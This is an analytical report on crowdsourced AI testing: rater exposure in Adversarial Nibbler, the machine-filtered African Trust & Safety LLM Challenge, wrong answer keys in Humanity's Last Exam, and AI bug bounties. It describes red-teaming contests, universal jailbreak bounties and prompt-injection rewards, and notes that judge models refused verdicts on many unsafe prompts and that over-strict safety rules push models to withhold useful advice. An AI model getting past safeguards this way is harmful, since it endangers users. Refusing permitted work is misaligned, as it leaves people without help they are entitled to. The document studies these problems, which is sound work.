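Contributors to a challenge like Adversarial Nibbler deliberately look for disturbing pictures and see many that they never submit. One contributor tried 7,161 prompts. Each prompt could return up to 12 pictures, so that person may have seen as many as about 86,000 pictures.

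*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a paper on the mental health of people who attack AI models to find their faults, compares this work with content moderation, which has well-documented psychological effects. It adds that these testers also have to invent the harmful material, document it and start again. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) says there is little direct evidence on how badly this affects them.

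The Nibbler organisers warned contributors, encouraged them to set their own limits and take breaks, and linked to advice on handling traumatic pictures. The professional raters had access to tailored support and saw each picture blurred until they clicked on it. The volunteers could email the team but had no counsellor, and because they were anonymous, the organisers could not easily tell who was struggling.

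Later projects did more to protect raters. The 637 diverse raters had all opted in to studies with harmful content. They saw the prompt first, chose whether to reveal the picture, and could skip it or leave the study. Some distress remained despite these precautions. Wang and colleagues counted 233 mentions of fear in the comments, more than of any other emotion.

PLACES let students drop out without penalty, and in Punjab it paid for a counsellor. About 39% of the students there used the service, which suggests that a list of links is not enough, though it doesn't show how many students were harmed. Releasing only the prompts and giving pictures to researchers on request, as Nibbler and PLACES both planned to do, also spares later readers some of the exposure.

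A leaderboard that adds up points encourages people to keep submitting prompts. A daily limit would reduce how much disturbing material each volunteer sees and make it harder for one person to supply a third of the test.

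## The African Trust &amp; Safety LLM Challenge: filtering 42,000 submissions by machine

In spring 2026, the African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge drew 42,329 submissions in African languages, and its organiser, Zindi, left most of the checking to software. By comparison, Adversarial Nibbler had 14 trained raters for 1,518 submissions. Zindi, a platform for data-science competitions, ran the contest with support from GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators. According to the launch announcement, Ecofin Agency's *GSMA and Zindi Launch Landmark African AI Safety Challenge* (2026), the contest would help define global safety standards.

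Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) offered five prizes of $400 to $2,000, totaling $5,000. Contributors had a month to upload text files containing one or more attacks. Each attack consisted of a prompt in an African language, an English version, the target model's response, and labels for the type of risk and attack. Zindi listed a target model for each language, but contributors ran the model themselves and pasted in its responses.

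In *Final Scores Are Live*, Zindi organiser meganomaly (2026) counted 4,010 files from 320 participants and a final benchmark of 4,216 items from 307 of them. About one attack in ten survived, but much of what the filter removed was probably the same attack uploaded again rather than bad attacks. The average participant uploaded 12 or 13 files with 10 or 11 attacks in each, and many files were revisions of earlier ones. But if everyone had only reworked a single file, there would have been about 3,400 different attacks, fewer than reached the benchmark.

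### The filter in order

A format check first removed attacks with missing labels, an unsupported language or an unlisted target model. A similarity model then removed near-duplicates. Two LLM judges, Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5, scored the remaining attacks out of 20 for validity, evidence that the model had failed, correct labels, and whether the attack was non-trivial or specific to a culture. Claude Sonnet decided when the judges disagreed. Finally, the organiser reran the prompts and kept those that reliably produced the same unsafe behaviour.

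meganomaly gives no pass mark, similarity threshold or number of repeat runs, and no count of what each step removed. Publishing these would cost almost nothing and would show which step shaped the benchmark most.

Putting the cheap steps first saves money, but removing duplicates before scoring may discard the wrong versions of an attack. If the software keeps only the first of three versions, that one may later fail the repeat test when the other two would have passed. The organiser could instead group the versions and choose among them after scoring.

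### How a similarity threshold works

A similarity model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For example, *SentenceTransformer based on Ghana-NLP/abena-base-asante-twi-uncased* produces 768 numbers for each text in Twi, a variety of Akan spoken in Ghana. Software then calculates the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The organiser picks a threshold, say 0.9, and treats any two texts with a cosine above it as duplicates.

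Suppose one person asks in Hausa about cleaning with bleach and vinegar, and another asks about bleach and water. The sentences differ by one word and might well score above 0.9 for similarity, although only the first mixture gives off chlorine gas. The filter would then drop one of them, possibly the dangerous one. Someone who copies the vinegar question and wraps it in a long story about a family cleaning business may score below the threshold. A lower threshold catches more disguised copies but also deletes more items that are different.

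The Twi model processes only the first 64 tokens (word fragments) of a prompt, so it would not distinguish between two prompts that have the same long opening but different requests at the end.

The result can also depend on the order of the prompts. Prompt B may score 0.92 with both A and C, while A and C score only 0.75 with each other. If the software starts with B, it removes both A and C, but if it starts with A, it removes only B.

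A multilingual embedding model should give translations similar vectors, so comparing the vectors can reveal when a contributor has translated one attack into eight languages. But researchers need sets of translated prompts to compare a model's safety across languages. An organiser who wants to filter duplicates and keep these sets can compare texts only within each language and record which items are translations of each other.

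### Two rules for the same duplicate

When different participants submitted near-identical attacks, the benchmark dropped the duplicates, but the leaderboard still credited attacks that people had created independently. If the duplicates had stayed in the benchmark, fifty versions of one popular trick would have counted fifty times in a model's unsafe response rate. The leaderboard, however, ranks people, and two people who think of the same trick have done the same work. Crediting only the first would be unfair to the second, who could not see the earlier submission.

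Software cannot determine from two similar texts whether one person copied the other. Zindi banned multiple accounts and private sharing between teams, but enforcing these rules requires other evidence, such as upload times.

The organiser wrote that the benchmark removes these duplicates "entirely", which could mean that it kept no copy of them. If so, it lost the attacks that several people thought of, which are probably the ones ordinary users are most likely to try. It would be better to keep one copy of each and record how many people found it.

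### What the scoring rewards

Quality made up 55% of the final score, diversity 20%, reproducibility 15% and effort 10%. Each participant or team was scored only on the strongest file they had uploaded.

| Rule | Gaming it blocks | Gaming it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One scored file | Climbing by uploading the same attacks repeatedly | Uploading many versions and keeping the luckiest |
| Quality, 55% | Filler and wrong labels | Writing to please the LLM judges |
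| Diversity, 20% | One template with small changes | Token items in languages the contributor doesn't speak |
| Reproducibility, 15% | Invented responses and flukes | Relying on old tricks that always work |
| Effort, 10% | Very thin entries | Padding |

The weights can favour a generalist over a specialist. Suppose a nurse writes excellent Hausa items on medical advice and gets 90% for quality but 30% for diversity. A rival who gets 75% for quality and 90% for diversity, with equal marks on the rest, beats her by almost four points, even though the nurse's items may be more useful.

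Luck also matters, because LLM judges are inconsistent. If scores for equally good files vary at random with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring of 12 files will on average score about 1.6 points above the mean, and the highest-scoring of 50 about 2.2 points. Zindi first allowed 50 uploads and later raised the limit. Replacing the chosen file's score with a new one would remove most of the advantage from luck.

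A file could hold any number of attacks, so the one-file rule does not limit anyone's share of the benchmark. Contributors averaged about 14 items each, but some may have supplied far more, as happened in Adversarial Nibbler, where one contributor supplied 37% of the submissions.

The prize money comes to about $1.19 per final item, close to Adversarial NLI's cost of $1.00 per item. But Adversarial NLI paid all its workers, while only five entries in the challenge won anything.

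### Invented responses

Contributors who paste in a model's response can also make one up. Four days into the contest, meganomaly (2026) announced in *Scoring Update* stricter evidence requirements and a new score for how believable and reproducible each response was, and re-scored everything. In the comments, one participant reported getting a made-up response past the evaluator. Another complained of scoring zero for genuine failures, apparently because of special characters in the prompt. A third, Koleshjr, proposed that the organiser run every prompt on its own servers and score only those outputs.

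Koleshjr was right, because a believable response is easy to fake, especially with another language model. (Bug bounties have a similar problem with machine-written reports.) On 13 April, meganomaly promised in *Feedback on Final Evaluation* (2026) that the organiser would re-run the attacks, humans would do the final evaluation, and each participant's two best files would count. The final account describes re-runs, but with LLM judges and one file per participant, and it does not mention human reviewers. Of these changes, the loss of the human check matters most for the benchmark.

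### How well LLM judges read African languages

In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three native speakers per language to label model responses as harmful, refused or off-target, then compared the majority label with the verdicts of three LLM judges on about 250 responses per language.

| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
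| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Yoruba | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |

Such error rates greatly affect what a filter accepts. Suppose 300 of 1,000 attacks show real failures and a judge correctly classifies 70% of those and 70% of the rest. It accepts 210 real failures and 210 false ones, so half of the accepted items are wrong. At 90% accuracy, it accepts 270 real failures and 70 false ones.

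A tie-breaker helps only when the first two judges disagree. If those judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they will agree on the wrong verdict in 9% of cases. Real judges probably make the same mistakes more often than that.

Other measurements are more encouraging. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers accepted 87% to 96% of GPT-5.6 Sol's labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. But approving a label is easier than choosing one from scratch, and GPT-5.6 Sol is a much newer model than Qwen 2.5. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested three judges, including a version of Qwen 2.5, on whether they could tell if models had complied with requests for misinformation. Their agreement with humans was typically above 85%, but notably lower in Igbo.

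Scoring submissions under Zindi's rubric required more than distinguishing compliance from refusal. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with a human annotator on four criteria. Their agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.83 to 0.10. On the two criteria with the lowest agreement, Gemini's scores averaged 0.57 and 0.51 points, while the human's averaged 0.05. A judge that scored submissions this generously would let through many weak attacks.

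An LLM judge can be consistent without being accurate. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), an LLM judge marked passages in Hausa stories, and its category labels matched across repeated runs 91% of the time. Measured against human labels, it scored only 0.46 out of 1 for choosing the right category. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that justified using a judge by its self-consistency alone, or by results from English.

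Judge models may also refuse to give a verdict, as happened in HELM Safety. Azime and colleagues got no verdict from Claude Fable 5 on 71% of unsafe prompts in African languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave no verdict on 36%, compared with 5% for the English versions. Claude Sonnet may behave differently, but the organiser should still state how the filter treats a missing verdict.

The evidence for Akan is even weaker. Azime and colleagues included Twi in their dataset but had people check the judge in only the three languages above. An organiser could fill such gaps by asking native speakers to rate 100 accepted and 100 rejected attacks in each main language. The rejected attacks matter as much as the accepted ones because nobody else will review them.

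### Failures that do not recur

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. If a prompt fails with probability *p* on each run, it fails all three runs with probability *p*³. Under a three-of-three rule, a prompt that fails 90% of the time has a 73% chance of staying in the benchmark. The chance is 12.5% for a prompt that fails half the time and 0.1% for one that fails 10% of the time. But if people sent a chatbot a prompt with a 10% failure rate 50,000 times a month, they would get about 5,000 unsafe answers.

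One contestant's tests give some idea of the loss. In *Probing the Safety Frontier of African-Language LLMs*, Yehoshua (2026) reported 15 attacks, of which 12 worked in all three runs and three worked in two. Requiring success in all three runs would have excluded a fifth of them. Yehoshua had already discarded attacks that were less reliable, so the share of unstable failures among all discoveries was probably higher.

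The result also depends on temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Yehoshua used 0.9, which is fairly random, on compressed copies of the models. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely next word, so three runs on the same machine mostly repeat the same test. Another participant asked meganomaly which temperature, numerical precision and software version the re-runs would use, but the thread contains no answer.

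The repeat test is still worth having because it catches invented responses, but it need not be pass or fail. An organiser could run each prompt 20 times and publish the failure rate with the item, so that users could choose their own cutoff.

### Uneven coverage

Swahili accounts for 33.4% of the items (about 1,400), Hausa for 21.6%, Yoruba for 14.1% and Igbo for 9.3%, according to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*. Amharic accounts for 3.3% (about 140) and Akan for 3.2%. The eight largest languages make up 95% of the items, which leaves about 210 for ten other languages and for prompts that mix languages.

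A model that failed every Amharic item and passed everything else would have an overall unsafe response rate of 3.3%. Results therefore need to be reported separately for each language, and even then the figures are rough for languages with few items. If the items were a random sample, a measured rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points in Swahili and 5 in Amharic.

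The choice of target models may explain part of the imbalance. Zindi listed *AfroLM*, a model that fills in missing words, for seven languages, including Wolof, Shona and Malagasy. AfroLM can't hold a conversation, so it can't refuse a request or comply with one. Four of the seven languages are also missing from its list of supported languages. None of the seven is among the benchmark's eight largest languages.

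The target model listed for Akan, Ghana-NLP's *abena-base-akuapem-twi-cased*, also only fills in missing words, so it is unclear how the benchmark came to include about 135 Akan items that supposedly made a model fail reliably. Contributors could work across several models and may have used a different one for these items. The organiser should specify which model they used.

Fixed quotas for each language would even out the coverage. Azime and colleagues collected nearly 2,000 prompts in each of ten languages, but a language model wrote the prompts and native speakers checked them, so the dataset didn't draw on the public's inventiveness. Despite its uneven coverage, the contest attracted prompts that mix languages, as many Africans do every day.

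### Publication and use

tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026) describes the benchmark as public and dates its publication to 29 July 2026. GSMA's page gives statistics but no download link or licence, and as of early December there seems to be no public copy of the items. The contest rules let people use and share "challenge data", even commercially, under the CC-BY-SA 4.0 licence, which requires credit and the same terms for adapted versions. It isn't clear whether this covers the finished benchmark or only the files that Zindi gave to contestants.

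No developer appears to have reported results either. According to tech.africa, the published material contained no failure rates for any model. Any scores for the target models would have the same bias as those in Dynabench.

The items might be easy for newer models. The Swahili target has about two billion parameters and the Zulu one 0.4 billion, both very small by current standards. Yehoshua beat two of the target models with well-known tricks translated into African languages. If leading commercial models pass nearly everything, the benchmark will be useful mainly for small local models. Zindi or GSMA could check this by running it on a few current models and publishing the scores by language.

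## Humanity's Last Exam: wrong answer keys in a prize-funded test

Humanity's Last Exam tests academic knowledge rather than safety, but it is relevant here because it is probably the best-audited set of crowdsourced questions. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing to AI developers, built it from questions that outside experts submitted for prizes. Anyone can download the exam, and the organisers and two outside groups have rechecked its questions. They found many wrong answer keys, where the contributor had marked an incorrect answer as correct.

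### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Contributors wrote a question, its answer and a detailed solution, and the organisers' website tested the question on several leading models. A short-answer question advanced to human review only if all the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better than chance. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the organisers' article in *Nature*, reports more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 stumped the models. Human reviewers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates. The organisers published 2,500 questions and kept a further set private.

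The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, and each question got one to three reviews in the first round. But reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Few graduate-level proofs can be checked that fast, so for many questions reviewers relied on the contributor's answer.

### Why the filter collects errors

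A question counts as stumping the models when their answers differ from the key, which can happen because the models are wrong or because the key is wrong.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 5% have a wrong key, and the models solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 of the 950 sound questions and leaves 190. It removes none of the 50 with wrong keys, because a correct answer doesn't match them. The share of wrong keys among the questions that stump the models is therefore

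0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 21%.

The filter has quadrupled the error rate without anyone becoming more careless. The effect also grows as models improve:

| Sound questions that the models solve | Wrong keys among the questions that stump them |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |

Repeating the exercise today with the same contributors and much stronger models would produce a worse set of questions unless the checking also improved.

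The calculation assumes that models never match a wrong key, but they sometimes do, either by chance or by making the same mistake as the contributor. If they matched a quarter of the wrong keys, the share would fall from 21% to 16%. The calculation also assumes that people submit each question once. Contributors could revise a question until the models got it wrong, but a contributor with a wrong key had no need to, because the question seemed hard on the first try.

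About one attempt in 5.4 got past the models, according to the exam's own numbers. If every attempt had been a separate question, the filter could have raised the share of wrong answer keys by a factor of up to roughly 5.4. For example, a share of 5% among the attempts could have risen to as much as 27% among the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers.

Human review can remove some of the wrong answer keys. If reviewers caught half of them and rejected no sound questions, the share of questions with wrong keys would fall from 21% to 12%. But Adversarial NLI's checkers only had to read a short passage, and reviewers who spend five minutes on an algebraic topology problem are unlikely to catch as many errors.

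### What the prizes reward

The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which was later published in *Nature*. For a graduate student, co-authorship may well have been worth more than $500. Nearly 1,000 people contributed to the final set.

To earn either reward, a contributor first had to write a question that stumped the models. Misleading wording can do that with much less work than a deep question. In an online discussion, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, Metacelsus complained that writers had gone for "gotchas" and quoted a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, so a model that answers radon, the rarest noble gas in nature, gets no credit.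 Oganesson is an artificial element that theorists expect would be a solid at room temperature. Physicists have only ever made a few atoms of it, each lasting about a millisecond.

One silly question proves little about the other 2,499, but Kaushik and colleagues' experiment with bonuses is better evidence that the prizes changed what people wrote. The exam's guidelines may have added to the pressure. They encouraged contributors to alter a question, for example by adding answer options, if a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. This reduces lucky guesses, but it also gets contributors used to adjusting a question until the models fail.

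The prize pool came to $200 per published question. An organiser could spend half of that on paying a second expert to solve each finalist question without seeing the answer key. At $50 an hour, this would pay for two hours per question instead of five minutes. Holding back part of each prize until the two answers agree would also give contributors a reason to check their own work.

### Three audits

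FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published its audit in July 2025. It had tried its software on the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions and noticed answers that looked wrong. Its experts then compared the keys and solutions with published research and estimated that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% of the answers (± 3.7 percentage points). The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

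In the organisers' own audits, students solved samples of questions in full. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions in the whole public set. After FutureHouse's criticism, they had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%.

In the largest audit, published in February 2026 as *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately checked the question, answer and written solution for all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each part, while several AI models attempted every question eight times to flag suspicious cases. In-house experts made the final decision and passed 668 questions unchanged. For those that seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and an in-house expert chose between them or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions.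 The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

| Audit | Questions | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree with the key after several reviews | 18% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | A single expert disagrees | 25% |
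| Organisers | Whole public set | Experts disagree with the key | 15.4% |
| HLE-Verified | Whole public set | Not confirmed as originally published | 73% |

### Why the audits differ

Most of the gap between FutureHouse's figure and the organisers' depends on how many experts must disagree with an answer before it counts as wrong. When the organisers counted every question on which even one expert disagreed, their figure rose from 18% to 25%, almost within FutureHouse's margin of error. The choice of voting rule mattered in the same way for Adversarial Nibbler's pictures.

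The two audits also used different standards of evidence. The exam allowed questions based on unpublished research, so a chemist who knows from the lab that a textbook reaction fails could write a sound question that contradicts the literature. FutureHouse would count that question as an error. But experts who agree with an answer key may be repeating a common mistake. Neither auditor was neutral, since FutureHouse makes software for checking claims against papers and the organisers had a benchmark to defend. For some of these questions, the honest verdict is "I don't know", which neither headline figure accounts for.

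HLE-Verified's 73% measures something different, because Zhai and colleagues passed a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound. They also counted flaws in the written solution, which don't affect any model's score. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Most of the flagged questions in engineering and the humanities were left as uncertain, probably more because of who was available to check them than because of their quality.

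The models' scores give a more comparable figure. Apart from random variation, only questions whose wording or answer changed can raise a model's score. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on those questions and 9.95 points on the whole test, so they must make up about 26% of it. The other models' scores give similar results. HLE-Verified's figure is therefore close to those of the other audits, although it covers more subjects.

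Some of these corrections are clear. One question described a patient with complete paralysis of a nerve that moves the eye, and the key wrongly placed the damage in the reticular formation rather than the midbrain. Other corrections are debatable, such as one about speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the target accepts when the same model plays both roles. The contributor's answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because the hardware rounds numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 100%, which is right in theory, but the contributor may have been describing what engineers measure.

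### What the corrections did to scores

Zhai and colleagues report average gains of 7 to 10 percentage points on the corrected test, and of 30 to 40 points on the questions with errors in the wording or answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5 points overall according to their table but 10.8 according to their text. Most of the other gains also differ slightly between the two, so the decimals are unreliable.

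All the authors work for Alibaba, several of them in the team that makes the Qwen models, and Qwen models were among those tested. The results show no obvious sign of favouritism. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, and four of the other six models in the table gained more. It tied with Claude Opus 4.5 on the original exam and finished just behind it on the corrected one.

A less obvious problem is that AI models helped to find the errors and suggest corrections. Experts made the final decisions, but a key that differed from every model's answer was more likely to be rechecked than a wrong key that matched the models' answers. The new keys may also favour answers that models usually give. Both effects would raise models' scores even if some corrections were mistaken.

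The repaired questions were easier than the rest. Grok 4.1 scored 8% on them before the corrections and 43% afterwards, compared with roughly 24% on the unchanged questions. Help from models in the repairs could explain part of this gap, but the filter would also produce one. Even an easy question passes the filter if its key is wrong, and once the key is fixed, many models can solve it.

### Repairs after release

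The organisers knew that five-minute reviews would miss errors, so after publishing the exam in early 2025 they paid members of the public to report them. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, this error bounty ended on 21 March 2025, and the organisers removed every correctly flagged question. They replaced some of these from a backup pool and finalised the exam at 2,500 questions on 3 April. FutureHouse's audit appeared three months later, so the short bounty evidently missed many errors. Wrong answer keys are harder to find than typos because the reader has to be able to solve the question.

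In the same revision, the organisers removed questions that were too easy to look up. They listed the questions that a model answered correctly with a search engine but incorrectly without one, then checked the list by hand. This makes sense for a test of reasoning, but it is another filter that misses questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that finds the right answer online is marked wrong, so the question is never listed.

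Phan and colleagues then announced HLE-Rolling, a separate copy of the exam that the organisers would keep correcting. The plan dates from September 2025, and Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* already described HLE-Rolling as launched in June 2026. Scale Labs' notice concerns a later version, dated 17 September 2026.

The September version also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set. This keeps the test difficult, but the questions moved into the public set can no longer be used to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public questions. Removing easy questions can also raise the error rate, because a question that many models solve almost certainly has a correct key. Suppose 150 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and the organisers replace 200 easy questions that have correct keys with 200 new ones that have the same 15% error rate. The number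 of wrong keys rises from 150 to 180. The organisers could avoid this by checking the replacements more thoroughly than the original questions.

The newest version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 cleaned and updated questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, now uses HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original exam as a legacy test. For most purposes the smaller, cleaner set is the better choice. The margin of error due to chance rises from about 2 percentage points either way with 2,500 questions to about 3 with 1,000, which is a small loss if the cleaning removed even half of the errors that the audits found.

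### Scores in late 2026

When the exam came out, OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% and GPT-4o scored 2.7%. These scores were low partly because of the filter, as with Dynabench's target models. In late November 2026, the best model on Scale Labs' leaderboard scored 54.8%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

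Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026). The increase from 54.8% to 68% can't be attributed to progress or to cleaner answer keys, because the questions also differ. About 27% of the Diamond questions (272 of 1,000) include pictures, compared with 14% in the original exam. Artificial Analysis used only the text questions when it ran the original exam, but it grades every model on all 1,000 Diamond questions, including models that can't see the pictures.

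Wrong answer keys matter more as scores rise. Suppose that the organisers' 15.4% error rate consists entirely of wrong keys and that no model ever matches them. They would account for about a sixth of the marks o1 missed in early 2025, but 60% of those Claude Fable 5.2 misses. A model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%. If the true error rate were 26%, that limit would fall to 74%, which Claude Fable 5.2 has already reached. A model that scored well above the limit would have to be matching wrong keys, most likely because it had seen them in training.

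### Wrong rules in a safety item

A safety item has a rule for judging the response instead of an answer key, and the rule can also be wrong. Suppose the contributor in Rosario asks how much lavandina (bleach) to add to tap water after a flood so that her family can drink it. Her rule is that any response recommending bleach in drinking water is unsafe. The target model gives the standard emergency advice to add a few drops of plain, unscented bleach per litre and wait half an hour. The reply is correct and could prevent a cholera outbreak, but the rule marks it as unsafe, and the item enters the benchmark as a successful attack.

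A rule can also be too lenient, such as one that accepts a recipe for chlorine gas as long as it mentions opening a window. The model then appears to pass, and an organiser who keeps only failures discards the item. Overly strict rules therefore accumulate in the benchmark.

Wrong answer keys could build up faster in a safety benchmark than in the exam, because current models handle most safety items well. If 5% of submitted items have a scoring rule that is too strict, and the target model responds unsafely to only 4% of the sound ones, then 57% of the apparent failures are false. Skilled attackers would lower that share by making the model fail more often on sound items. But checking is also harder, because a safety benchmark needs the open-ended and subjective questions that the exam banned.

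Wrong keys also do more harm in a safety benchmark than in the exam. In the exam, a knowledgeable model loses a mark for a wrong key, and a developer can't gain much by training on the item except by memorising the key. If a tenth of the items in a safety benchmark have rules that are too strict, a model that always responds well is recorded as having an unsafe response rate of 10%, while a model that refuses everything has a rate of zero. A developer who tries to close that gap will teach the model to withhold useful advice, such as how to make water safe to drink.

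Organisers can borrow the method of solving a question without seeing the key. Before accepting an item, they could ask someone who knows the subject, here perhaps a public-health nurse, to write the best response she can without seeing the rule. If the rule marks her response as unsafe, either the rule is wrong or she and the contributor disagree about what counts as harm. Organisers should find out which before scoring any model on the item.

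## Bug bounties: paying for reports of single failures

In a bug bounty, a company or software project pays outsiders who report faults in its product. AI developers have extended the idea to harmful behaviour by their models, so in principle a developer could pay the woman in Rosario for a transcript in which its chatbot recommended mixing bleach and vinegar. Bounties are a good way to find failures and get them fixed, but they provide little information about how often a model fails. Since 2025, machine-written reports have also overwhelmed many of the people who check submissions.

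### From report to payment

A company running a bug bounty first publishes a scope, which lists the products and kinds of fault it will pay for. Anthropic runs a public security bounty on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with researchers. The bounty covers Anthropic's infrastructure and code but excludes harmful content and jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Under the May 2026 rules, Anthropic asks for one fault per report, with steps to reproduce it and a working demonstration.

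Somebody then has to check the report. The free data-transfer program curl has billions of installations and had seven people checking reports in 2025. They usually reply within an hour, but assessing a report takes hours or days and often several people, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025). If the fault is real, they agree with the reporter on a severity from low to critical and write a fix. In a paid programme, the severity usually determines the reward, and the details normally become public once users can install the fix.

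When several people report the same fault, Anthropic pays only the first whose report it can reproduce. Zindi's leaderboard credited everyone who found an attack independently. Paying once makes sense for a company that needs to hear about a fault only once, but it gives people a reason to report quickly rather than thoroughly.

### Bounties for AI harms

For a week in the summer of 2021, Twitter ran a bounty for algorithmic bias, which Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) describes as the industry's first. The company had dropped an algorithm for cropping pictures after users found that it favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) let anyone with a HackerOne account submit evidence of other harms. The company awarded $7,000. The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled,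 and Arabic* (2021) reports that entrants showed the algorithm also disadvantaged elderly and disabled people and Arabic text.

A much larger event, a contest rather than a bounty, followed in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. There, 2,244 people tried to make chatbots misbehave. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists eight developers whose models were tested, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* counts 17,469 conversations, and participants made 2,702 submissions for judging. According to ITPro Today, judges accepted 76% of submissions on faulty maths, 61% on false geography and 45% on false legal information.

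Participants chose what to submit, so these percentages are not failure rates. If each submission came from a different conversation, only about 15% of conversations led to a submission, and people had little reason to submit the rest.

The 2024 event was closer to a bounty. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) notes that it moved from one-off prompts against several models to reporting flaws in a single model, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants wrote 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a possible $10,000. Each report had to show that OLMo departed from its published documentation, and a single bad answer wasn't enough because every language model gives some.

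Many of the hackers were used to testing software, where one working attack proves a fault, so they sent in single prompts. To keep them interested, the panel began paying $50 for a good single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. So many $50 jailbreaks arrived that the panel stopped paying for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer, frustrated first by the refusals and then by this change, later documented systematic failures and earned $2,350 in total.

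Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. The panel changed the documentation to rule out using OLMo for legal advice, which warned users but did not change the model.

Current safety bounties are narrower. In March 2026, OpenAI opened one that covers, among other things, planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists a top reward of $7,500. OpenAI excludes general jailbreaks, including those that only produce information people can easily find with a search engine. The woman in Rosario would therefore probably earn nothing, though OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear fix.

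The largest rewards are for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across many dangerous questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biosafety test, from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for one that could help people misuse a model to make weapons of mass destruction. Both programmes select who can take part.

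### The missing count of attempts

Suppose models A and B each have 50 valid reports, but attackers made 1,000 attempts on A and 100,000 on B. A failed in 5% of attempts and B in 0.05%, a hundredfold difference that is missing from the bounty records because they list only the failures. A bigger reward or a more popular product attracts more attempts, so the safer model could easily have more reported failures.

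Published totals have the same problem. OpenAI's separate security bounty rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That total could reflect weak software, diligent researchers or both.

Counting attempts helps, but the success rate depends on which participants the organiser counts. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a new set of filters around one of its models. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats, that four of them got through all eight questions, and that one of the four had a universal jailbreak. The four shared $55,000. Their success rate was 1.2% of the 339 participants, but that count included only people who had passed at least one question. In all, 13,960 people tried the demo, which puts the success rate at 0.03%, about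 40 times lower.

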